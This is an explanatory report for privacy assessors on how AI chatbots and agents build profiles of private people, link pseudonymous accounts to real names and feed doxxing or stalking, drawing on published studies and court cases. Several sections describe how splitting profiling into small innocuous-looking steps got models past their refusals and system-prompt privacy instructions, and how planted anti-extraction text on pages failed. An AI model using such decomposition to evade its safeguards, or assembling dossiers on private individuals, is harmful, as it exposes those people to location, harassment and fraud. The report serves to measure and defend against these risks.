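The other two-thirds would have led to unrelated people or to whoever now lives at the target's former address. Grok's errors protected some of the people it was asked about but endangered others. Its recall is unknown because Futurism did not report how many of the 33 people had a current address online. If all of them did, recall was 30%.

All 33 requests sought private people's details, so the test could not detect needless refusals. For example, the rival chatbots' refusals do not show whether those chatbots would also withhold a mayor's office number.

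Checking consistency takes many repeats. A chatbot that discloses an address in 5% of conversations will pass a single test 19 times out of 20. Over ten separate conversations, though, the chance of at least one disclosure is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

An assessor needs 59 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the disclosure rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Each repeat sends out the volunteer's name again, so the volunteer should agree to the number of repeats beforehand. A later update to the model, the search tool or the filter can make the result out of date.

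## Measuring what an agent can assemble from scattered pages

A chatbot that answers one question about Marta Lind discloses a few details at most, but an agent asked for everything about her can work for twenty minutes and return nearly a hundred facts. Testing the agent is harder because much of the danger comes from what the facts reveal together, and because nobody knows beforehand how many there are to find.

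### Why an agent finds more than a search

A search for "Marta Lind" misses the café review because she signed it with her nickname, but an agent can find the nickname on the running club's page and search for that next.

The agent also checks each new page against the facts it has already collected. It should discard a page about a dentist named Marta Lind in another country, and if a newer staff page gives different hours, it should replace the old ones. One wrong match can make all later queries search for the wrong woman. IcebergExplorer, Chen and colleagues' agent, therefore returns to the original name and employer in each of up to five rounds. After each round, it notes what is still missing and draws conclusions from facts found on different pages.

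Agents collect personal data much more accurately and completely when they can open web pages. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Go Online*, had models list the students in 50 computer science professors' research groups. When GPT-4o could open pages and follow links, its precision and recall were both 99%. With a search engine alone, neither exceeded 28%, and without the web both were below 1%. The search tool returned only short extracts, which often mixed up several people's details. Results also depended on whether a model followed links that only might lead to a list of students. GPT-4o did, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to stop and found no list for 10% of the professors. This was an easy test, though, because the answers came from lists on the professors' own pages.

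Du, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what planning and checking add in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. Their system, AutoProfiler, reads the posts of a single account and divides the work among four agents. One plans, one fetches posts in batches, one extracts personal facts, and one removes duplicates and resolves contradictions. The researchers masked names, places and numbers in the tweets of well-known people, then asked GPT-4 to name each person from the finished profile. GPT-4 named 72% of them correctly when only the extracting agent was used, and 92% when all four were. Using all four agents raised the cost per person from $0.23 to $0.59.

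GPT-4 could use what it had memorized about these people, so neither percentage applies to private individuals. Some of the improvement may also come from the full system processing more than twice as much text. But AutoProfiler also did better on invented people, whom no model could have memorized. With GPT-4, it inferred the right occupation for 95.4% of them, compared with 73.9% for the single-prompt method that Staab and colleagues had used on Reddit comments. The gain was less than one percentage point for sex, which the simpler method already inferred well.

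### Three tiers of information

Chen and colleagues sort the facts in a profile by how much work it takes to get them:

- Direct information is stated on a page, such as Marta's job at the clinic.
- Contextually inferred information is implied by a single source. The school newsletter doesn't give her son's age, but it implies that he is at primary school.
- Aggregated information appears in no single source, like the hours when Marta's home is empty.

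Sixty people rated how invasive each tier would be in six situations, such as dating or communication between neighbours. They rated aggregated information as the most invasive and direct information as the least. Yet when asked whether profiling someone from public data invades that person's privacy, they gave answers across the whole scale, from "not an invasion" to "very severe". People can evidently dislike the result of aggregation without agreeing that collecting the facts was wrong. Most participants were men who knew chatbots well, so other groups may answer differently.

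### Thirty researchers

For their main test, Chen and colleagues randomly chose 30 first authors from a recent computer science conference and got their consent. They gave the agent only each person's name and main affiliation. Two people checked the facts by hand. The table shows averages per person, with the numbers of right and wrong facts calculated from the published accuracy.

| Who searched | Facts | Right | Wrong | Minutes |
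| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 89 | 7 | 21 |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 80 | 21 | 14 |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 65 | 5 | 5 |
| IcebergExplorer with Qwen3 Coder | 19.2 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o with its own search and reasoning | 9.2 | 8.5 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Doctoral students | 15.4 | 15.4 | 0 | 18 |

The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which found 95.93 facts with a precision of 93.05%:

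95.93 × 0.9305 ≈ 89 right, leaving about 7 wrong

GPT-4.1 found slightly more facts, but three times as many of them were wrong. Without web access, each model produced few facts and got at most 7% of them right. This fits the earlier evidence that models memorize little about most private individuals.

According to the abstract, the agent achieves more than 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3. The run with GPT-4o met the 10-minute limit, but the Gemini run took about 21 minutes, longer than the students needed. Gemini did cost less than $3. It used about 565,000 tokens per person, which would cost $2.83 even if all were charged at $5 per million, the higher of the two rates in the paper.

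The human searchers, whom the paper calls "experts", were three doctoral students in computer science. They used slightly more pages per person than the Gemini agent, 14.6 against 12.8, but recorded about one fact from each page while the agent recorded seven or eight. Most of the agent's lead therefore comes from writing down more of what each page contains, and a person paid to list every detail could probably close much of the gap. The agent's advantage is that it can do this tedious work when profiling thousands of people.

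Chen and colleagues also say that their agent, IcebergExplorer, found over five times as much information as the best ready-made product. The comparison seems to be with Meta AI, which returned 18 facts per person, almost all of them wrong. Among the rivals, GPT-4o with its own search and reasoning found the most correct facts, and IcebergExplorer found about ten times as many.

The total is also a poor measure of harm. Most of the facts concerned accomplishments, such as papers and prizes, or links to the person's online profiles. Survey participants rated accomplishments 3.1 out of 7 for sensitivity, compared with 6.9 for location and 7.0 for health. Gemini was 99% accurate on accomplishments but 83% on location, 80% on contact details and only 59% on basic identity (name, ethnicity, sex and age). An assessor should therefore report precision for each kind of fact, because an average of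 93% can hide much weaker results for the facts that would help someone find a person's home.

### Thirty volunteers

Chen and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to profile 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations. The model found an average of 67.83 facts per person in six minutes. The volunteers checked the results and judged 92.33% of the facts correct. If the 67.83 includes incorrect facts, as the totals in the main test do, that is about 63 correct and 5 incorrect facts per person.

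GPT-4.1 scored only 79% with the researchers, and its claims about their personal attributes scored just 21%. The volunteers' results may have been higher because they could confirm things that an outside checker could not, such as whether a description of their personality was true. But people may also accept a vague or flattering description that fits almost anyone. The study can't separate these explanations, so an assessor should ask volunteers to mark vague claims.

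Only 70% of the pages the agent cited were accessible and about the right person. This is a serious problem for an audit, because volunteers can't ask anyone to remove a fact if they don't know where it appears online.

One volunteer's profile shows how aggregation works. The agent went from the volunteer's home page to a public account about hobbies, where no single post was sensitive. Together, the times and places of the posts revealed a weekly journey between two cities and the location of the family home. The agent also estimated the volunteer's wealth from the restaurants in the posts. The volunteer confirmed the findings and was deeply shocked.

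About three-quarters of the volunteers found information that someone had published without their consent, and all of them said they could not control the sources.

### How visible academics are

Universities publish staff pages, and academics put their names and email addresses on their papers. Chen and colleagues chose researchers as a worst case for this reason, and they acknowledge that half of their main participants were scholars. Their results are probably higher than they would be for someone like Marta.

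Kim and colleagues gave models the email addresses of 33 academics and 27 people in other jobs, and had them write a personalised message to each person. Depending on the type of message, zero to four of the academics said it contained nothing true about them. As many as 11 of the 27 others said the same, even when the model had searched the web. The groups are small and the models date from 2024, but the difference is large.

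The headline figure from that study needs care too. Kim and colleagues report a precision of up to 95.9% in collecting personal data. That figure is really the share of 570 computer science professors for whom GPT-4o found a correct email address in at least one of five attempts. Five independent attempts that each worked only 47% of the time would do about as well:

1 − (1 − 0.47)⁵ ≈ 0.96

Most of the addresses were also of a kind that universities publish on purpose. The study's average of 2.2 cents and 9.1 seconds per person comes from the weaker agent, which could search but not open pages, so it doesn't apply to the version that got the best results.

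Stronger models have since replaced those in both studies, and they can probably find more and make fewer mistakes. Their developers may also have made them more likely to refuse. An assessor should use the published figures to help design a test, then run it on current models.

### Estimating what the agent missed

Chen and colleagues' checkers judged only what the agent returned, so neither of their tests measured recall, and nobody knows how many facts the agent missed. Test pages about an invented person avoid this problem.

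For a real volunteer, comparing two different agents gives a rough estimate. Suppose one finds 90 correct facts, the other finds 80, and 60 appear in both profiles. If the agents' successes are independent, the share of the second agent's facts that the first one also found, 60 out of 80, estimates the first agent's recall at 75%. The total number of findable facts would be:

90 × 80 / 60 = 120

However, both agents tend to find the same easy facts, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The first agent's true recall is therefore probably below 75%, and more of the volunteer's information is exposed than either profile contains.

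### Hundreds of posts on one platform

An agent can build a detailed profile of someone from a single website if that person has posted there for years. Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments. It inferred about 86 attributes per user. In one case, a user's worry about fitting into a small sports car gave a clue to their height.

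In the paper's Twitter test, AutoProfiler reportedly needed about 30 seconds, compared with an hour for a person. Those accounts averaged 123 short tweets. The Reddit accounts contained about 14 times as many words, so profiling them would presumably take longer.

The accuracy of the Reddit profiles is also less certain than it looks. Two of the researchers checked 1,000 of the attributes and agreed with every one that AutoProfiler had given a high confidence score. But, as in the Reddit experiment by Staab and colleagues, no users confirmed the answers, so if a user had lied about their age in a post, the false age would have counted as correct.

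Fewer than 5% of the users had revealed an explicit identifier such as a name. Those who revealed the most sensitive facts tended to reveal fewer identifying ones, which gives them some protection as long as nobody links the account to a person. Agents can sometimes make that link. The 2026 paper on *AgentDoxx*, a set of tests for such agents, reports 43 verified matches among 1,250 anonymized interviews (3.4%).

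A company that runs both a social network and an AI search tool can offer such profiles to all its users. In April 2025, users of the Chinese social network Weibo suspected that its AI search was drawing on private posts, according to a brief account by Mireshghallah and Li. A financial news item from that May, 格隆匯's *微博-SW(09898.HK)一季度淨收入3.97億美元 月活用戶達5.91億* (2025), quotes Weibo's chief executive as saying that AI search was now open to all users. Weibo had 591 million monthly users at the time.

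A summary of hundreds of public posts can feel as intimate as a summary of private ones, so suspecting that a search tool has access to private posts is weak evidence that it does. An assessor could test the suspicion by having a volunteer put an invented fact in a private post and later asking the tool about the volunteer from another account. If the answer included the fact, the tool must have had access to the post. If it didn't, the tool might still have access and have left the fact out.

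Chen and colleagues later tested AI tools on Weibo and other platforms with ten usernames each. Weibo's tool responded to indirect requests for a profile but not to direct ones. The researchers reported the problem to the platforms whose tools produced profiles, but only five replied, and Weibo did not.

### Six reasons the facts are there to find

Chen and colleagues trace the exposure to six properties of public information, which they call root causes:

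- Persistence: copies survive in archives and on other sites after someone deletes the original. In one reported case, an AI app gave out a person's social media ID even though the post it came from was gone.
- Linkability: a shared username or a link on a home page connects accounts that the person meant to keep apart.
- Readability: software can extract text from pictures and hidden data from files. Of 49 PDF files that the agent collected, 15 revealed their author in this way, and 7 of 49 images still held details such as the camera model or location.
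- Identifiability: a rare name or nickname fits only one person.
- Inferability: likes and follows suggest beliefs that the person never stated.
- Composability: harmless facts combine into a sensitive one.

The list helps an assessor work out who could act on each fact. Marta can change the nickname on her café review, but only the clinic can shorten its staff page. The list doesn't show which change would help most, because Chen and colleagues did not remove one property at a time and measure how much the profile shrank. An assessor could find out by creating test pages about an invented person and running the agent before and after a change, such as replacing a shared nickname.

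### Why instructions to refuse failed

Chen and colleagues tested whether a developer could stop profiling by giving the model a standing instruction not to identify or profile private individuals. They tried it on four models at four stages of the agent's work, with 389 to 586 cases at each stage. The instruction blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and stage. In the other, GPT-4o blocked 6.88% of cases when combining facts from different sources. That figure overstates the instruction's effect because it includes answers that failed only because of faulty formatting.

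Models probably refuse less often inside IcebergExplorer because it divides the work into small steps and never gives them the whole task. Each request, such as judging an extract or updating a list, looks like ordinary office work. The clearest evidence comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused to profile any of the 30 researchers as part of Google's own deep research product but refused only 3% of the time inside IcebergExplorer. An assessor who tests only a company's own app may therefore wrongly conclude that its model cannot build profiles.

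A refusal rate for single steps can understate the effect on a whole profile. If an agent makes five requests, each with a 6.88% chance of refusal, and one refusal ends the run, the share of runs that fail is:

1 − (1 − 0.0688)⁵ ≈ 30%

GPT-4o's refusal rate in the main test, without the added instruction, was also 30%. The instruction may have added nothing.

Access to the web also seems to make models less likely to refuse. Without it, Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of requests for a profile and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70%, but neither refused any when it could search and reason. The comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues used the developers' APIs for the tests without search and the consumer apps for the others. When Kim and colleagues asked models to write deceptive emails, adding web tools led to a similar change in GPT-4o and Claude, but Gemini continued to refuse.

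### Text planted on a page as a defence

People can also try to protect themselves by adding false details to their own pages, or instructions for a model to ignore its task. Chen and colleagues took this defence from *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024), which had found that GPT-4 could extract email addresses from invented profiles with 100% accuracy and phone numbers with 98%. Against IcebergExplorer, the added text worked in at most 0.23% of cases, and using both kinds together blocked nothing.

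The test used the wording from the earlier study, and new wording might work better until developers adapt to it. Even then, planted text could protect only pages that the person controls, and Marta cannot add it to the clinic's staff page or the school's newsletter.

Chen and colleagues recommend that publishers of such pages change their practices, for example by removing hidden data from files and using initials in prize announcements. They also want developers to look for the repeated pattern of searches that profiling produces. They tested neither idea. They used the agent's lists of sources to help volunteers send removal requests, and report that publishers took down the original pages and later copies. They do not report rerunning the agent to see how much of each profile was gone.

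## Measuring whether pseudonymous accounts can be linked to real people

A pseudonym lets people write about an illness, a debt or a bad employer without giving their name. Even a detailed profile of such an account does limited harm while nobody knows whose it is. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues published the most thorough tests so far of whether language models can identify the person behind an account. They considered someone who wants the name behind an account, someone who knows a name and wants to find that person's secret account, and someone who wants to link two pseudonymous accounts.

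### Accounts with known owners

Testers need to know who owns a pseudonymous account to score a guess about it, and people who hide their identity well don't reveal this. Lermen and colleagues therefore made their test cases in two ways.

One method used Hacker News accounts whose owners had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model removed details that led directly to the owners, including personal websites, social media handles and code repositories, and replaced the names of projects they had founded with general descriptions. It kept their interests, their universities and the names of colleagues and local cafés, because searching for a colleague's name finds the colleague rather than the account holder. The test measured whether a system could match the accounts to the LinkedIn pages again.

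The other approach was to split one person's Reddit history in two and treat the halves as separate accounts. In one test, the team separated comments in the largest film forum from those in five smaller ones. In another, it separated older comments from newer ones and discarded the year of comments in between, so that the two halves would not cover the same news. These halves probably resemble each other more than a person's open and secret accounts would, because people hiding their identity can change what they talk about.

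The team began with an agent that searched the web for one person at a time. It named 226 of the 338 Hacker News users correctly:

recall = 226 / 338 ≈ 67%

precision = 226 / (226 + 25) ≈ 90%

It did worse on two small groups of Reddit users and on a set of interviews with scientists.

| Group | People | Right | Wrong | No name | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
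| Reddit users on academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users seeking career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 27% | 82% |

(The Hacker News counts add up to 337, so they leave out one person.) Many of the career-advice users wrote about software engineering in general terms, without naming an employer or project, which probably explains the low recall. The 90% precision for this group is based on only ten guesses, so the true figure could be as low as about 60%.

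### Four stages of bulk matching

The agent relied on a search engine that nobody outside the company can inspect, and it gave only one pair of precision and recall figures for each group. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system, which compares one large set of accounts with another in four stages:

1. Extract: a model reads each account's posts and summarises the facts that set the writer apart, such as a city, a job or an unusual hobby.
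2. Search: software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then shortlists the 15 or 100 candidates closest to the target.
3. Reason: a model compares the target with the shortlist and picks the best match. In some tests, a stronger model then checks the choice.
4. Calibrate: the system scores its confidence in each match, or ranks the matches against each other, and keeps only those above a cutoff. A higher cutoff raises precision and lowers recall.

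Suppose Marta Lind has a pseudonymous account on a forum about debt. The summary of her posts might record that the writer runs before dawn, works at a clinic and has a son who plays chess. A search could find dozens of accounts with similar facts, and a model might pick out the only one that also mentions helping at a chess club on Wednesdays. The system would then have to decide whether that was enough to name her.

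For comparison, the team adapted the algorithm that Narayanan and Shmatikov used on Netflix ratings. The table shows recall when the cutoff was set so that 99% or 90% of the named matches were correct.

| Test | Targets | Candidates | Older algorithm, 99% precision | New system, 99% precision | New system, 90% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkedIn pages to Hacker News accounts | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
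| Reddit histories split by film forum | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Reddit histories split by time | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

Most of the improvement on LinkedIn came from the reasoning stage. Choosing the closest embedding found 4.4% of the accounts at 99% precision, and having models read the shortlist raised that to 45.1%.

The jump from 0.1% to 45.1% makes the new system look a little better than it is, because the older algorithm was a weak comparison here. It was designed for tables of ratings, and the adapted version could use only 332 attributes, such as programming languages and employers. Lermen and colleagues did not compare their system with software that identifies authors by their writing style.

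The 45.1% is also less stable than it looks because it is based on about 445 correct matches and only four or five wrong ones, so a few confident mistakes could move the cutoff substantially. In the team's analysis of pool size, with the same 89,000 candidates, recall at 99% precision was 33.0%. At 90% precision, the two analyses differed by no more than about a percentage point, so those figures are safer to quote. The abstract of Lermen and colleagues' version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, keeps the main conclusion but gives no figures and omits the test that split accounts by time.

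### More candidates and more writing

A larger pool of candidates makes matching harder, but not by much. At 90% precision, the system found 68.3% of the LinkedIn users' accounts among 1,000 candidates, 63.2% among 10,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to these and other results, where *N* is the number of candidates:

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(*N*)

The rate falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of candidates. The formula gives 45% for a million candidates, though that is far more than in any pool tested.

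How much a person has written matters more. In the film test, each summary contained only opinions about films. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users who had discussed only one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. Nearly half of the users were in the one-film group, which explains the poor overall result.

In a blog post about the study, Lermen and colleagues write that a model can infer where people live and what they do "from a handful of comments", then search for them. The tests provide little evidence that so few comments are enough to identify someone. When the study split accounts' comments by time, each half had at least 100 comments. An assessor can measure how the number of posts affects identification by running the same test on a volunteer's latest 10, 100 and 1,000 posts.

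### Why once-linked accounts are easier targets

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their subjects were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. Because these people had put their LinkedIn page on their Hacker News profile, they could freely mention their employer, university and colleagues, and deleting the link afterwards leaves years of such remarks in place. Someone who opens an account to write about a violent partner may avoid these details from the first post. The Hacker News users also had a public page for the agent to find, which many people don't have.

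Other things may also link the accounts, such as the shared usernames that Chen and colleagues list among their root causes. To prevent misuse, Lermen and colleagues do not publish their agent's settings, so readers can't tell whether the agent could reach the original Hacker News profiles, which still showed the LinkedIn links. *AgentDoxx* tested agents on people who had identified themselves on a Reddit forum, and removed all search results from that forum.

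Lermen and colleagues accept that for these reasons their recall may be too high. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should also apply to ordinary accounts, since a well-calibrated system should not make more mistakes on them.

### When most targets cannot be found

All 338 Hacker News users had a LinkedIn page, so the agent always had a right answer to find. Suppose instead that someone runs it on 1,000 accounts and only 100 of the owners have left enough traces online to identify them. At 67% recall, the agent names 67 of those 100 correctly. It named the wrong person for 25 of the 338 Hacker News users, or 7.4%. If that rate holds for all 1,000 accounts, it also names 74 wrong people:

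precision = 67 / (67 + 74) ≈ 48%

At $1 to $4 a search, the run would cost $1,000 to $4,000, and more than half of the names would be wrong.

This result depends on the assumption that the agent guesses wrong equally often whether or not there is a right answer. It might guess less often when nobody fits, or it might settle for someone similar and be wrong more often. Even among people it could have found, the rate of wrong guesses varied from 3% for the career-advice users to 20% for those on academic forums. With 67 right answers, the lower rate would produce about 28 wrong ones and a precision of 71%, and the higher rate would produce about 200 wrong ones and a precision of 25%.

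Lermen and colleagues avoided this assumption when they studied the Reddit accounts split by time. They added about 5,000 accounts that had no match among the candidates and measured the errors on them separately. They then calculated precision like this:

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Here *p* is the share of targets that have a match, *R* is recall, *W* is the share of targets with a match that the system links to the wrong account, and *F* is the share of targets without a match for which it names any account. The example above sets both *W* and *F* to 7.4%.

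A system can keep *F* very low by guessing only when it is extremely confident. According to the paper, model-based matching still found at least 9% of the accounts that had a match, at 90% precision, even when only one target in 10,000 had one. I doubt that the data can support this. At those odds, 90% precision requires *F* to be about one in a million, but the team measured *F* on only 5,000 accounts. The system must have made no guesses on those accounts, because a single one would have cut the calculated precision to about 4%. But zero errors on 5,000 accounts is also compatible with a true rate of 3 in 5,000, which would make precision less than 2%.

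The evidence is much better for the case where 100 of 1,000 targets have a match. With the same strict cutoff, the system would find about nine of them and make at most one or two mistakes. This comparison is rough because it is based on matching halves of Reddit accounts, not searching the web for names. Still, it suggests that a careful user could get a few reliable names, while a reckless one would get many more correct names but also dozens of wrong ones.

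An assessor can measure *F* directly by mixing invented accounts with those of volunteers. An invented account has no owner, so any name the agent returns for it is wrong. If the agent returned no names in about 60 tests of invented accounts, that would suggest a true rate below 5%.

Some services pass people's questions to a chatbot without their names, so that its developer can't tell who is asking. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise users by comparing new conversations with old ones. They correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of the users in SWE-Chat, a collection of programmers' sessions with coding agents, but for at most about 10% in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Both results allowed a 10% rate of false matches for people who were not in the old records. If 100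 people were in the old records and 900 were not, the WildChat figure would mean at most about 10 correct matches and about 90 false ones.

### The Anthropic interviews

Most of the people in these tests had already made their identities public, but Pham's chatbot users and the participants in Anthropic Interviewer had not. In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of interviews in which an AI system asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details.

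Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, describes finding identifiable participants within a day of the release. Li selected the 24 scientists who mentioned published work and had a model search for each publication. It found the right one for six of them, and each interview took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. A paper can have several authors, but some of the publications were theses, which have only one.

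Two later teams repeated the exercise. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 of the scientists and judged that their agent had identified nine. *AgentDoxx* covers all 1,250 interviews. Its first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of those came only from finding Anthropic's dataset online. The researchers then repeated the searches and generally counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 matches.

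| Study | Interviews available | Interviews searched for a name | Matches | Share of those available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li | 125 | 24 | 6 | 4.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 125 | 33 | 9 | 7.2% |
| *AgentDoxx* | 1,250 | 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% |

None of the teams had the participants' real names to check against. Li compared each transcript with the publication in detail, which provides strong evidence. Agreement between repeated runs is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat a mistake.

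When Li suggested taking the data down and asking participants for consent again, Anthropic replied that they had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. People can agree to publication without realising that a stranger could find their name for fifty cents, and Li points out that the interviewer had told participants from the general workforce that their words "won't be personally attributed to you".

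*AgentDoxx* also generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so that the correct identities were known. The best models named the person in about 48% of them. Professors were the easiest to identify, with an average recall of 51% for confident answers, and actors were the hardest, with 6%. This may be because a research topic can be unique to one professor, while actors share their credits with the rest of the cast. Few of these people were private individuals, since about half were journalists, film-makers, company founders or professors.

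For the six strongest set-ups, keeping only the answers that the model itself rated as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. But some models were badly calibrated, so an assessor has to check calibration for each model.

### Links that nobody asked for

A model can also identify someone while doing an unrelated job. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), agents received anonymized records and a second source that contained names. When the user asked only for an ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 still linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A company that has an agent summarize "anonymous" staff complaints could therefore receive a name it did not request. An assessor should search the output and logs of such tools for names.

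The same researchers repeated the Netflix experiment using agents instead of a specially written algorithm. Given two noisy ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5. The researchers also gave an agent 40 search histories from a 2006 AOL release and confirmed ten identities. They had chosen those 40 from about 1.6 million for their distinctive clues, so the results are weak evidence about the average user.

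### Naming a writer from one text

The newest models can sometimes name a writer without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 17%.

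Success depended on how much the person had posted. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% by people with none. The model identified usernames rather than real names, and each comment came from the same account as the writing it had presumably seen in training. The Reddit test therefore doesn't show that a model can link someone's open account to a secret one.

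In a second test, Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model presumably recognised the reviewers from their published work. When it also had the conference's public list of reviewers, it named the writers of 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews, even though some reviewers were not on the list.

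Desai and colleagues found that asking a model to rate its familiarity with a name or username is a simple way to predict who is at risk. Fable 5.2 was right in all five repeated runs for 92.7% of comments by the Reddit users it rated most familiar, but for only 0.4% of comments by users it rated unfamiliar. An assessor can ask for the same rating of a volunteer's usernames before running longer tests. A low rating is reassuring but not conclusive, since more reasoning raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8% to 38% on accounts it rated only slightly familiar.

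So far, this method poses little risk to someone like Marta, who posts a few reviews a year, but a private individual who has written in one specialist forum for a decade may be as recognisable as a published author.

### Limits on bulk access to posts

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can download posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. They did not test these measures, but their results allow a rough estimate of how much a download limit could help. If someone could copy only 1,000 of the 89,000 Hacker News accounts, chosen at random, that pool would contain about 1% of the people being sought. Even at 68% recall, the system would find fewer than one in 100 of those sought.

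A stalker who knows that their victim keeps bees, though, can copy one small beekeeping forum instead of choosing at random. The limits would also do little against an agent that needs only one account's posts and a search engine, or against a model that already recognises the writer. They don't affect old copies either. For example, the Reddit comments that Lermen and colleagues split by time came from an archive that anyone can download.

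Developers could also monitor for deanonymization or train their models to refuse it. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic that this would work, because the steps involved, such as summarising posts and ranking profiles, look like ordinary work. How often a model answers also depends on the product through which it is used. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of Desai and colleagues' 1,258 Reddit comments in Anthropic's coding app, but for only 14 through the API. Developers could evidently make refusals more common.

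*AgentDoxx* compares several other defences on 143 artificial interviews, each already identified by at least one model. The table shows the average accuracy of 12 set-ups.

| Defence | Correct names |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar details | 62.0% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Deleting phrases that a trained model flags as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
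| Telling the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

The privacy instruction worked best on average, but in *AgentDoxx* it failed completely on some models. A similar instruction had blocked almost nothing in Chen and colleagues' agent, which never gave its models the whole task. Such an instruction also protects people only if whoever runs the model includes it. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found it, so the name could still be in the search logs. Ko and colleagues found that a privacy instruction also made agents worse at their legitimate task.

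Masking is the usual way to prepare interviews and chat logs for publication, but at least one model still identified 85.3% of the masked interviews. The identifying detail was often an ordinary phrase, such as a job described together with a project and its dates. Adding false details prevented every model from identifying the speaker in 44 of the 143 interviews, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. False details also make the text less truthful and can point to someone else. When a model's search results included the right name but its answer was wrong, it usually named another real person.

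## Judging the risk of doxxing, stalking and fraud

Tests of chatbots and agents show what someone could learn about a private individual, but not how often anyone acts on it. Court records and press reports give part of the answer. An assessor should keep four harms separate, because the evidence for each is different:

- Being located: someone uses the details to find the person.
- Being harassed after exposure: strangers contact or threaten the person. This often follows doxxing, which means publishing or passing on private details, such as a home address, without consent.
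- Being deceived: a fraudster uses personal details to make a message believable.
- Being mistaken for someone else: any of these happens to the wrong person.

### Being located

The clearest case is older than language models. In 1999 a New Hampshire man who was stalking a woman ordered details about her from an online broker, Docusearch. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire's *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc* (2003) sets out his orders:

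| Ordered | Request | Price | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 July | Date of birth | $20 | Birth dates of other women with the same name |
| 30 July | Social Security number | $45 | Correct number |
| 3 August | Employer | $109 | Nothing, and a refund |
| 20 August | Employer, second attempt | $109 | Work address, on 8 September |
| 6 September | Home address | $30 | Home address, the next day |

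He spent $204 after the refund. Five weeks after receiving the woman's work address, he drove there, shot her dead as she left, and then killed himself. He had already given the broker a home address for her in July, so the work address was probably the most useful thing he bought. A subcontractor got it by phoning her and lying about who was calling. Today an AI agent might read it on a staff page like Marta's.

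The court ruled that brokers must take reasonable care when they sell someone's details, because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable, especially when the broker doesn't know the client or the client's purpose. But it also held that a work address is not private if the public can readily see where the person works, so obtaining one by deception does not invade that person's privacy. The court was answering a federal judge's questions about New Hampshire law and did not decide whether the broker, Docusearch, had been careless. The ruling doesn't settle what an AI company owes to people whose addresses its chatbot looks up.

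In a more recent case, a gunman murdered the Minnesota state representative Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home in June 2025. Another lawmaker and his wife survived a shooting at their home. 404 Media's *The People Search Sites in the Suspected Minnesota Killer's Notebook* reports that investigators found a long list of people-search sites in the suspect's car, along with the names of more than 45 officials, with Hortman's home address beside her name.

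Accounts differ on whether the suspect used the sites to find the addresses. EPIC (2025) states that court documents show he did, and an expert quoted by The Record calls the evidence of data broker use "overwhelming". But the FBI affidavit, in the passage The Record quotes, says only that he identified the sites, and The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that it was unclear whether he had used them. The newspaper's version is safer because, although the notebook is strong evidence of how he planned to search, he could have found the addresses elsewhere.

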